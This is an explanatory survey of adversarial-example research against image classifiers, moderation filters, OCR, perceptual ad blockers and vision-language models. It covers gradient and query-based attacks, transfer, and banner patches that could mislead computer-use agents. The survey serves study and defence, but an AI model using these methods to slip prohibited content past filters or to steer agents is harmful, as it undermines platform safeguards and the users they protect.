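# Adversarial examples against content moderation filters and software that reads screens

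## How software reads images and screens, and why small changes can mislead it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, while a person still sees what was there before. In the open textbook *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, Maaroof (2025) gives the usual example of a kitten photograph that still looks like a kitten after a faint pattern is added, but that an image classifier labels a dog. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that hardly perceptible changes could mislead deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition. They found the changes by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same altered image could also mislead a second network trained on different photographs.

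These errors matter most when software acts on a picture before a person checks it. One example is content moderation, in which a platform decides which posts, images and videos to carry, label, restrict or remove. An upload filter may test each new picture for nudity or violence, compare it with known illegal images, or read the words in a meme.

Screen scraping means extracting information from what a program displays instead of from its underlying data. For example, an office automation tool copies figures from the window of an old accounting program that has no export function. A phishing detector compares a screenshot of a login page with the appearance of a real bank's page. Some ad blockers identify advertisements by their appearance. In a computer-use agent, a model receives screenshots of the desktop and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands. Reading the screen is appealing because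 a publisher can rewrite a page's code without visitors noticing, but changing the page's appearance affects everyone who uses it.

### From a picture to a decision

Most of these programs follow the same steps. The program decodes an uploaded file or captures the screen to get a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (for red, green and blue) that commonly range from 0 to 255. It resizes the grid to fit its model's input and may cut it into regions. The model then classifies each region or transcribes its text, and the program acts on the result by deleting the upload, hiding the advertisement, warning the user or clicking the button.

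*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes this chain for ad blockers. Some blockers cut a page along its HTML structure and examine each picture or frame separately, while others pass the whole screenshot to the model. The whole-page blocker that the researchers built for their tests shrinks a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels to 416 by 416, so each pixel the model receives covers about twelve screen pixels. The program then hides whatever the model has marked, so it acts on the model's mistakes unless the designer adds a further check.

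Different types of model produce different outputs. A classifier outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, and software usually converts the scores into probabilities. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence. YOLOv3, the detector in Tramèr and colleagues' whole-page blocker, proposes 10,647 boxes per image and keeps those with a confidence above 0.5. Optical character recognition (OCR) outputs a string of text. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text.

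A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. A simple version, the average hash, shrinks the image to a fixed size, takes the mean brightness, and writes 1 for each pixel above the mean and 0 for the others. Suppose four pixels remain, with brightness 10, 20, 100 and 200. Their mean is 82.5, so the code is 0011. Brightening the whole picture by 20 also raises the mean by 20, so the code stays the same. To compare two images, a program counts the positions where their codes differ and declares a match if the count is low.

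A small change to one pixel alters this hash only when the pixel is close to the mean. With brightness values of 10, 82, 100 and 200, the mean is 98 and the code is again 0011. Darkening the third pixel from 100 to 97 lowers the mean to 97.25. The pixel is now below the mean, so the code becomes 0001.

### What counts as a small change

An altered image can be written as x + d, where x is the original image as a list of pixel values and d is the alteration, a list of the same length. The most common rule limits every entry of d to at most e in size, where e is called the perturbation budget. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four of its 255 steps. Some studies instead limit the overall (Euclidean) length of d, which permits a larger change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

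The budget only approximates what people can see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values greatly without anyone noticing. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues did not use the usual budgets when they tested average hashing, which is insensitive to most small changes in pixel values but sensitive to other alterations that people overlook.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. Evasion means making a detector or filter miss something it should detect, and a false trigger means making it detect something that is not there. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and see outputs. An attacker who cannot inspect the target can prepare an altered image against a different model and then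 try it on the target. If the image also misleads the target, this is called transfer.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. The rate means little unless the reader knows the goal and which attempts were counted. Making a small research classifier give any wrong label is much easier than making a commercial model produce a chosen sentence.

### Searching for the alteration

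Random noise within the budget rarely changes a model's answer, so attackers search for an alteration that does. With white-box access, they can use the same mathematics that trains the model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answer is. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both methods use the gradient, which gives, for each weight or pixel value, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly.

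Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
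3. Move every value by a small fixed step, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set: return any value that has strayed more than e from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answer changes or the allotted steps run out.

In symbols, the next image is P(x + a · sign(g)), where x is now the current image, g the gradient, a the step size and P the projection. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the answer the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

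Mądry and colleagues tested how reliable the search is on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The loss levelled off after a few steps. For each of five images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method based only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this but don't prove it. An isolated point with a higher loss could still exist in the permitted set, so a failed search doesn't show that an image has no adversarial version.

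The same procedure works on models that answer in text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows this with PaliGemma 2, a small open model that Google released in December 2024. An encoder converts the picture into tokens, the units a language model uses to process text. The model joins these to the tokens of the question and computes a score for every token that could come next. When given a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, the model answered "stop". The attack used the gap between the scores for "stop" and "go" as its loss. After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" led by 13.3 to 9.1 after eight steps and by 13.7 to 5.6 after twenty.

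This example used one picture, one question and full access to the model, so it shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. Older classifiers could only give wrong answers from a fixed list, whereas the same search made PaliGemma 2 answer "eject", a word the designer of a stop-or-go system might not have planned for.

PGD as described fits its alteration to one picture. A universal perturbation is a single alteration that works on many different images, so an attacker who has one does not need to run a new search for each picture. To find it, the attacker applies the same d to every image in a collection, adds up the loss, and searches for the d that gives the best total. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern misled advanced classifiers on natural images with high probability and carried over to other networks.

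The alteration also has to work when a camera moves, the light changes, or a browser places the picture at a different spot on the page. Attackers handle this with a technique called expectation over transformation. At each step of the optimisation, they randomly shift or rotate the image, or change its brightness, and look for an alteration that works on average across these versions.

Without this, according to NVIDIA, a patch (a visible area that the attacker may fill freely) must be placed exactly to the pixel and would be unlikely to work as a printed sticker. On a screen, too, an attacker normally controls only a limited area, such as one banner advertisement in a page that an agent is reading. The search then changes only the banner's pixels. If no person is watching the screen, the attacker may not need to keep the change faint.

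### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small changes can mislead deep networks because the networks behave too much like linear models. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A simple linear detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. To lower the score, an attacker reduces each pixel value by e where the weight is positive and raises it by e where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by e times the size of the weight, so with n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score falls by e × m × n. Because n grows with the size of the image while e stays fixed, small changes can add up to a large drop in the score.

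A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 416 × 416 × 3 = 519,168 inputs. Suppose the weights average 0.001 in size and each input can change by up to 2/255, which is far too little to notice. The score can then move by (2/255) × 0.001 × 519,168, or about 4.07. A picture that scored +2 can fall to about −2.07, which lowers the estimated probability that it shows an advertisement from 0.88 to 0.11 under the usual logistic formula. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its upward and downward effects on the score mostly cancel. If every weight were exactly 0.001 in size, random signs would typically move the score by about 0.006, some 700 times less.

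Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If this near-linearity is the weakness, one step along the sign of the gradient should often be enough to mislead them. The researchers named this step the fast gradient sign method. With the same budget, it made one deep network misread 89.4% of altered digits.

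The linear account may also explain transfer: models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change in a direction that misleads one tends to mislead another. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear one. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer. Averaging twelve networks did not remove the weakness, and the group still misread 91.1% of digits altered to fool it as a whole.

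### Patterns that people do not notice

The arithmetic explains how a large shift accumulates, but not what the weights respond to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the weights respond to real regularities in the data. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so if photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the category, a classifier will use them as readily as it uses ears or a tail. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They correlate with the correct label in ordinary images, but a small permitted alteration can make them indicate a wrong one.

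They tested this with training data that look mislabelled. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to another category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of what is plainly a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version they chose the wrong category at random. In the other they chose it by a fixed rule, so a classifier that relied on what people can see in the pictures would always learn the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

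| Training data | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet subset, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing among ten categories would give 10% accuracy. In the random version, a little visible information can leak into the labels, though a separate check showed that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the visible content points away from the right answer. Accuracy still stayed well above chance, so the faint alterations must have carried information that holds for ordinary photographs.

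This is another reason adversarial examples transfer between models, since separate models trained on similar data will pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures, and adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Changes to an image that people don't notice can still be meaningful to them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that when the alterations generated from several networks for the same image are averaged, the noise cancels and recognisable shapes emerge, in one case a frog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image and scored well above chance on most of the images.

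### What remains disputed about the cause

Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and Crawford and colleagues set out to measure how often another cause is responsible. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial example made for the original also shifted the copies' outputs. If it did, the alteration probably used a pattern in the data that all of them had learned. If it did not, they classed the example as an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one particular network.

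The balance between the two causes depended on the attacker's budget. At 1/255, 64.3% of successful examples barely moved the copies, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A separate test used examples made not to transfer. Applying the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training returned about 86% of them to their original label. Both causes are therefore real, at least for small networks on small pictures, and the predictive patterns dominate once the attacker has a moderate budget.

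A newer explanation concerns how networks store concepts. Networks store more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that an attacker can shift many unrelated concepts at once so that the overlaps add up to a wrong answer. In artificial tasks where they could calculate the best attack in advance, PGD found nearly the same one (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. They present superposition as a sufficient but not a necessary cause of the weakness, and as an addition to the older explanations. *Adversarial Examples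 Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on toy models and one standard image network, ResNet18.

Others explain this vulnerability through geometry. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while a network still confidently assigns it to a given category. For a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one category, it was about 10 to 20, depending on the method. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of possible images, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions extended in fewer directions were more resistant to attack.

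That is a correlation, and the comparison is slightly uneven. The set of images that people accept is wider than the set of natural photographs, since people would also call a photograph of a cat with some static on it a cat.

According to a different geometric argument, adversarial examples are unavoidable in pictures with many pixels. The proofs rely on the assumption that the images of each category spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, tested this assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures, and found that each category occupies a tiny volume of that space. When they put their measurements into one of the best-known results, the guaranteed minimum probability that an adversarial example exists was below zero, so the result guaranteed nothing for these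 images.

Yet attacks got easier as resolution rose, across the range of networks the researchers trained. For one classifier, the average squared change needed to mislead it on 90% of the seed photographs fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The researchers leave open whether this is due to how geometry and real images interact or to how engineers design networks. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists geometry, non-robust features and local linearity as explanations.

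## First attacks on commercial image filters and text recognition, 2013 to 2018

The first experiments on adversarial examples required full access to the network. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network assign it to a chosen category while keeping every pixel value valid. They could only approximate this minimum, but for every picture they tried, they found a change that fooled the network and was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich".

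This search depends on the model's weights, which a commercial image service doesn't reveal. Customers send a picture through a programming interface (API) and receive labels, often with scores. An attacker must therefore either make adversarial examples on another model and rely on them to transfer, or search using only the output the service returns.

Early results on transfer were mixed. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Alterations just large enough to mislead a network trained on one half misled networks trained on the other only 5% to 8% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the alterations from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

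The fast gradient sign method then made the attack possible with little computation, because it takes only a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that the attacker doesn't need the exact gradient, because a large enough alteration will work even if it points only partly in the gradient's direction. This helps both ways of attacking a hidden model, since both use an approximate gradient.

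### Attacking through a substitute model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute network to imitate a hidden model, then attacked the substitute. They started with 100 to 150 pictures of handwritten digits, had the target service label them, and trained the substitute on those labels. They then shifted each picture slightly in a direction that changed the substitute's output, had the service label the new pictures, and trained again. Each round doubled the collection. Pictures chosen this way revealed where the service switched from one label to another, whereas substitutes trained on randomly chosen points failed to learn.

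The researchers first tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on customers' data. MetaMind's network read 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly, while the substitute read only 81.20%. The researchers then altered 10,000 test digits to mislead the substitute, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and MetaMind's network misread 84.24% of them. In another run, they began training the substitute with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute read only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but the attack still succeeded on 78.72% of the altered digits. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its boundaries between categories are in roughly the same places as the target's.

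The same approach, using 800 queries to each service, misled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of altered digits and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a follow-up from the same year, reported that adversarial examples also carried over between models trained by quite different techniques. It used substitute models to imitate decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as neural networks.

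These results have limits. Amazon, Google and MetaMind had trained the target models automatically on digits that the researchers uploaded, so none was a ready-made filter that other customers used. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a simple linear classifier, a type with little capacity to resist such attacks. An alteration with a budget of 0.3 would also be easy to see in most photographs.

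In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) worked under conditions closer to those of an attack on a real image service. They prepared their pictures on publicly available substitute networks, without querying the target. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly.

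Untargeted alterations made for one network transferred well to the others, which classified only 5% to 39% of the altered pictures correctly. Targeted alterations almost never transferred, with another network giving the chosen wrong label at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for alterations that misled four networks together, reasoning that these were more likely to mislead a fifth. The fifth network then gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the pictures, depending on which network they had left out.

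They sent pictures from these experiments to Clarifai, a company that sold image classification. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels differed from those of ImageNet. Clarifai labelled all 100 original photographs correctly. The researchers also submitted 400 altered versions, half of them targeted. Most of the untargeted ones misled the service. The targeted ones gave these results:

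| Alteration made for | Labels unrelated to the picture | Labels close to the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| One network (VGG-16) | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

In one case, the researchers altered a picture of rose hips so that it would be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". They judged by eye whether labels were unrelated or close, so the percentages are approximate. The alterations were also large. In the four-network attack, the typical change (root mean square) was about 31 of the 255 brightness steps, nearly eight times a limit of 4 steps. Alterations with a typical change below two steps misled the network they were made for but didn't transfer well to others.

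Liu and colleagues also questioned the linear explanation of transfer, which holds that separate networks learn nearly the same weights. If so, their gradients for the same picture should point in similar directions, but the gradients of ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular. In the example they plotted, the networks' boundaries around the correct category still lined up closely, which may be enough for an untargeted alteration to transfer.

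### Estimating the gradient from the answers

An attacker without a good substitute can estimate the target's gradient by sending it many slightly different versions of one picture. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies, a method for optimising a function whose formula is unknown. Let F(x) be the score that the service gives picture x for the category the attacker wants. The estimate of the gradient is:

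g ≈ (1 / 2kσ) × Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k

Each uᵢ is a random pattern with one number for every pixel value, σ is a small number that keeps the pattern faint, and k is the number of patterns. The attacker records the score with each pattern added to the picture, then with the same pattern subtracted. The pattern enters the sum with a positive weight if adding it gives the higher score, and a negative weight if subtracting it does. The attacker then uses the estimate g in PGD in place of the true gradient.

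The method needs many queries because each pair of answers measures the slope in only one direction. The network in the researchers' main tests took pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. Measuring the slope separately for every value would take two queries each, or 536,406 for a single gradient. Random patterns need far fewer queries but give a crude estimate. If the score changes linearly over such small distances, an estimate from 100 patterns would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 to the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. The search still makes progress, but it takes many steps, each with a new batch of queries.

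The number of queries also depends on how much information the service returns. Ilyas and colleagues tested three cases on InceptionV3, a public ImageNet network. For each picture, they chose a wrong category at random as the target and let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 steps.

| Answers available to the attacker | Pictures tested | Success rate | Median queries |
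|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top category and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top category only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the network returns only its top answer, the target category is usually missing, so the attacker has no score to raise. The researchers solved this by starting with a photograph of the target category and gradually changing it into the original picture while keeping the target category as the top answer. When the network returned no probabilities either, they estimated a score by adding random noise to the image and checking how often the top answer stayed the same. Each estimate took many queries, which raised the total to millions.

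The researchers then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels customers' pictures. It returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that were not probabilities, and Google had not published the full set of labels. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the researchers produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but was labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. "Snow" was still listed, at 84%. The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the InceptionV3 tests.

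This demonstration used one picture, so it gives no success rate. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reported that the attack took about 20,000 queries. The first version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), called it the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system. The 2018 version claimed only the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision and acknowledged the earlier attack on Clarifai.

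Clarifai's prices suggest what such an attack might cost. The company sold a detector for sexual images that returned a probability, and after the first 2,500 queries it charged at least $2.40 per thousand. At that rate, 11,550 queries would cost about $22, and 2.7 million about $6,500. Ilyas and colleagues cited the detector only for its prices and did not attack it. Attack methods soon became simpler. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) took patterns from a fixed set and added them to the image or subtracted them from it, one at a time. They demonstrated the method on Google's service too.

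### Random noise against Google's labels

Some months before the first report of the attack on Google Cloud Vision, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) showed that impulse noise could change the service's labels without a substitute model or an estimated gradient. Impulse noise sets randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 255. The researchers started with noise on 5% of each picture's values and added 5 percentage points at a time until every label was different. In their April 2017 tests on the service's demonstration website, a teapot was labelled "biology" at 10% noise and an aeroplane was labelled "bird" at 20%.

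On 100 ImageNet photographs, the attack needed 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. The noise increased in steps of five percentage points, so the attack took about three attempts per picture on average. For 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8% noise. It also found no text in a picture of printed words with 35% noise, although people could still read the words.

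Impulse noise can push a pixel value across the entire range, unlike noise limited to small changes, and anyone looking at the picture will notice the specks. The test therefore showed that Google's service tolerated visible damage less well than people do, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to hidden patterns. This matters for moderation because an uploader may not care whether a picture looks clean, as long as its audience can recognise it.

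This weakness also seemed easier to repair. When Hosseini and colleagues ran the noisy pictures through a standard noise filter before submitting them, the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. They did not test whether an attacker who knew about the filter could get past it with a different alteration. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported that the service had become more robust to altered inputs but still mislabelled rotated pictures. Researchers tested simple edits of this kind against newer systems in 2026.

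### Changing the words that software reads

Text recognition software is harder to attack than a classifier because the attacker usually wants to change the output to a particular word and must leave the rest of the line intact. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. Its trained model is public, so they had full white-box access.

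The version they tested reads a whole line at a time. For each narrow slice of the line, its network gives a probability for every possible character or a blank. The program then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so the sequence "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Many sequences produce the same word, and the probability p of a word is the sum over all of them. To make Tesseract read the text t′ instead of the real one, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

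c × (−log p(t′ | x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term falls as the target text becomes more probable. The second is the squared size of the alteration, and c sets the balance between them. Pasting in letters altered one by one did not work, because neighbouring letters affect how the network reads each slice. An alteration that turns "include" into "exclude" may fail to turn "internally" into "externally".

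Song and Shmatikov chose 120 pairs of opposites with similar spelling, such as "hire" and "fire", and rendered the words in 16 font styles. The text recognition program Tesseract read the opposite word in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the style, and the rate was above 90% for 13 of the styles. They also altered images of emails released from Hillary Clinton's correspondence. In one, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". In another, it read a sentence about President Obama's decision to increase US forces in Afghanistan as one about a decision to decrease them.

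A single misread word can have further effects because OCR output often goes to another program. That program receives only the text, so it cannot check the word against the image, and often no person reads the text either. An attacker can therefore choose the misreadings that most affect the next program, even if the resulting sentence makes no sense. In one film review, Tesseract read "fun" as "junk" and made a few other errors, which lowered a classifier's positive score from 0.91 to 0.07.

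Song and Shmatikov measured this effect on 250 reviews from each of two collections. The review classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on one collection and to 0% on the other. In a test on news documents with four topics, Tesseract produced the intended false text 84.8% of the time, and the topic classifier put 86.3% of the texts in the category that the attacker had chosen. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, since the researchers used only texts for which they had already found word changes that misled the classifier. A platform that extracts the words from a meme and sends them to a text filter has the same two-stage design, though the researchers did not test such a platform.

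The attack also transferred poorly to other OCR programs, and alterations strong enough to survive printing were usually so noisy that Tesseract rejected the image. Tesseract did still read one altered word as its opposite after the researchers printed and scanned it. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) found that flipping a single pixel was enough to make a later version of Tesseract output a different English word in about half of 100 images of printed four-letter words.

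### What researchers believed by 2018

By 2018, these researchers regarded attacks on commercial models with hidden weights as practical. Papernot and colleagues called their method a realistic threat to remotely hosted classifiers. Hosseini and colleagues wrote that someone could get inappropriate images past a filter by adding noise, and Ilyas and colleagues concluded that limiting an attacker's queries and information did not make a system safe. The experiments strongly support the narrower claim that hiding a model's weights does not protect it, but the evidence about upload filters was much more indirect.

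None of these studies submitted prohibited images to a filter that removes them. The researchers mostly changed general labels such as "teapot" or "skiing", and Hosseini and colleagues did not test the part of Google's service that flags adult or violent content. A moderation filter makes a narrower decision, often whether to allow or block an image, so these results don't measure its error rate. Evasion could be easier, because the attacker needs no particular wrong label, or harder, because the company may have trained the filter specifically for that decision.

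The researchers also had more feedback than an ordinary uploader gets. Google and Clarifai returned labels for any picture, and Google added scores. A social network may reveal only whether a post stays up. This is closest to the case that took a median of 2.7 million queries. A platform can also suspend an account after repeated violations. Papernot and colleagues suggested that attackers could spread their queries over many accounts, but did not test this against a platform that was trying to detect it. Transfer avoids most of these queries, which is one reason researchers later returned to it for attacks on commercial vision-language models.

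Platforms often resize and compress uploads, and both can disturb a faint pattern. They may also combine several detectors with user reports and human review, so misleading one model might only delay removal. In the studies of commercial image services, the researchers judged for themselves that people could still recognise the altered pictures, and none measured how much damage an audience would tolerate.

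## Ad blockers that classify the rendered page, 2017 to 2019

From 2017, developers began to build ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The image services in the early experiments only returned labels to whoever had sent the picture, but an ad blocker immediately acts on its classification by removing part of a page. The companies that supply the page lose money each time the blocker correctly identifies an advertisement. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether such programs could withstand an attacker, in what they believed was the first use of adversarial examples on a real problem in web security.

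### Why developers turned from page code to pixels

Most ad blockers rely on filter lists, which are rules that volunteers write by hand. EasyList, the most widely used list, has tens of thousands of rules. One rule may stop the browser from fetching anything from a known advertising address, while another hides any page element named "Ad3Right". A publisher can defeat either rule by changing the address or the name.

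On 9 August 2016, Facebook announced a code change that made its advertisements very hard to block. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) explains that ad blockers' hiding rules could select a page element by its own properties or by those of the elements around it, but not by what was inside it. Facebook gave advertisements and ordinary posts identical outer elements and kept every difference inside. Two days later, Adblock Plus claimed that EasyList's volunteers had a solution (Meyer, 2016, *Ad Blockers Claim They’ve Already Beaten Facebook’s Attempt to Stop Them*). Facebook changed its code again, and in spring 2017 Adblock Plus still could not block advertisements in the news feed. Storey and colleagues report that the change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, roughly $1 billion a year, although people were using the desktop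 site less.

Facebook still had to show the word "Sponsored", because American and European rules require advertisements to be recognisable, but it disguised the word in the code. The BBC's *Facebook's hidden battle against ad-blockers* describes how Facebook split the word into pieces of one or two letters, added invisible letters so that the code read "SpSonSsoSredS", and put the word into ordinary posts, where more code hid it. When developers of the ad blocker uBlock Origin found a name in the code that identified the advertisements, Facebook replaced it within two days. Adblock Plus took a month to overcome one update in December 2018, instead of the usual few days, according to Privacy International's *Facebook changes block adblockers*.

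Quartz reported that the hidden letters inadvertently turned the label into gibberish for screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people, and that ad blockers found ways around the letters. Facebook fixed the label after journalists asked about it.

None of these methods changed what sighted visitors saw. Storey and colleagues therefore proposed perceptual ad blocking, which ignores the names and addresses in a page's code and uses only what a person can perceive. They argued that publishers would find this much harder to evade, because a publisher can't tell in advance which visitors run an ad blocker and would have to redesign its advertisements for everyone. An advertising label that people could no longer recognise might also be illegal. They added that an ad blocker runs with more privileges than the page's own scripts. Narayanan wrote in *The future of ad blocking* that this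 difference favours users, and MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Can’t Win Against Ad Blockers, and Here’s the Proof* reported the same view of an earlier version of the tool.

### Ad-Highlighter, Sentinel and Percival

Storey's group released Ad-Highlighter as a Chrome extension in April 2017, and it soon had about 30,000 users. It marked advertisements instead of removing them, to avoid legal and ethical problems. On Facebook, it looked for blocks of a certain size, such as news feed items 450 to 550 pixels wide, and then for the word "Sponsored" or a link to Facebook's page about advertising. On other sites, it looked for AdChoices, a small logo that many advertising networks place in the corner of their advertisements. Over 60% of a sample of 183 advertisements from leading news sites carried the logo. The program compared images with stored copies of the logo by average hashing, and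 could also use the text recognition program Tesseract to find the word "AdChoices".

Tramèr and colleagues call this design element-based. The program picks out elements such as images from the page's code and gives each one to a classifier. It still depends on the code to find the right elements, so it is open to the old tricks with page code. The news site CNN, for example, stored several logos in one image file and used style rules to show only the part it needed. A visitor saw an ordinary AdChoices logo, but Ad-Highlighter received the whole file and failed to recognise the logo. A publisher could also cut a logo into fragments, or add so many dummy images that the ad blocker would run out of time.

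Adblock Plus took the opposite approach with Sentinel, a page-based design that gives the classifier the whole screenshot and no information from the page's code. In *Sentinel is Online*, Woolford (2018) asked users for screenshots of their Facebook news feeds, which the company would use to train a neural network to find advertisements. Sentinel used the object detector YOLOv3.

A frame-based program divides the page into smaller areas and classifies the rendered picture of each. A natural unit is the iframe, a separate page embedded in a site's own, often so that an advertising network can fill the space. Percival is also frame-based, but it classifies individual images. *PERCIVAL* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) describes building it into the open-source browser Chromium and the related browser Brave. The browser passes each image to a neural network between decoding and displaying it,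 so the network receives the image regardless of what code loaded it. The program scales the image to 224 by 224 pixels, classifies it in about 11 milliseconds and blanks it if the network labels it an advertisement. The model takes up 1.76 megabytes, whereas Sentinel's took up over 200.

Percival agreed with labels based on EasyList for 96.76% of 6,930 images from news sites. On Facebook, it hid 248 of 354 advertisements and wrongly hid 68 of 1,830 other items during 35 days of ordinary browsing with two of the researchers' own accounts. Its accuracy there was 92%, but a program that never hid anything would have scored 84%. Facebook was harder because its news feed contains advertisements that look much like posts and unpaid company posts that look much like advertisements.

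### Seven classifiers under test

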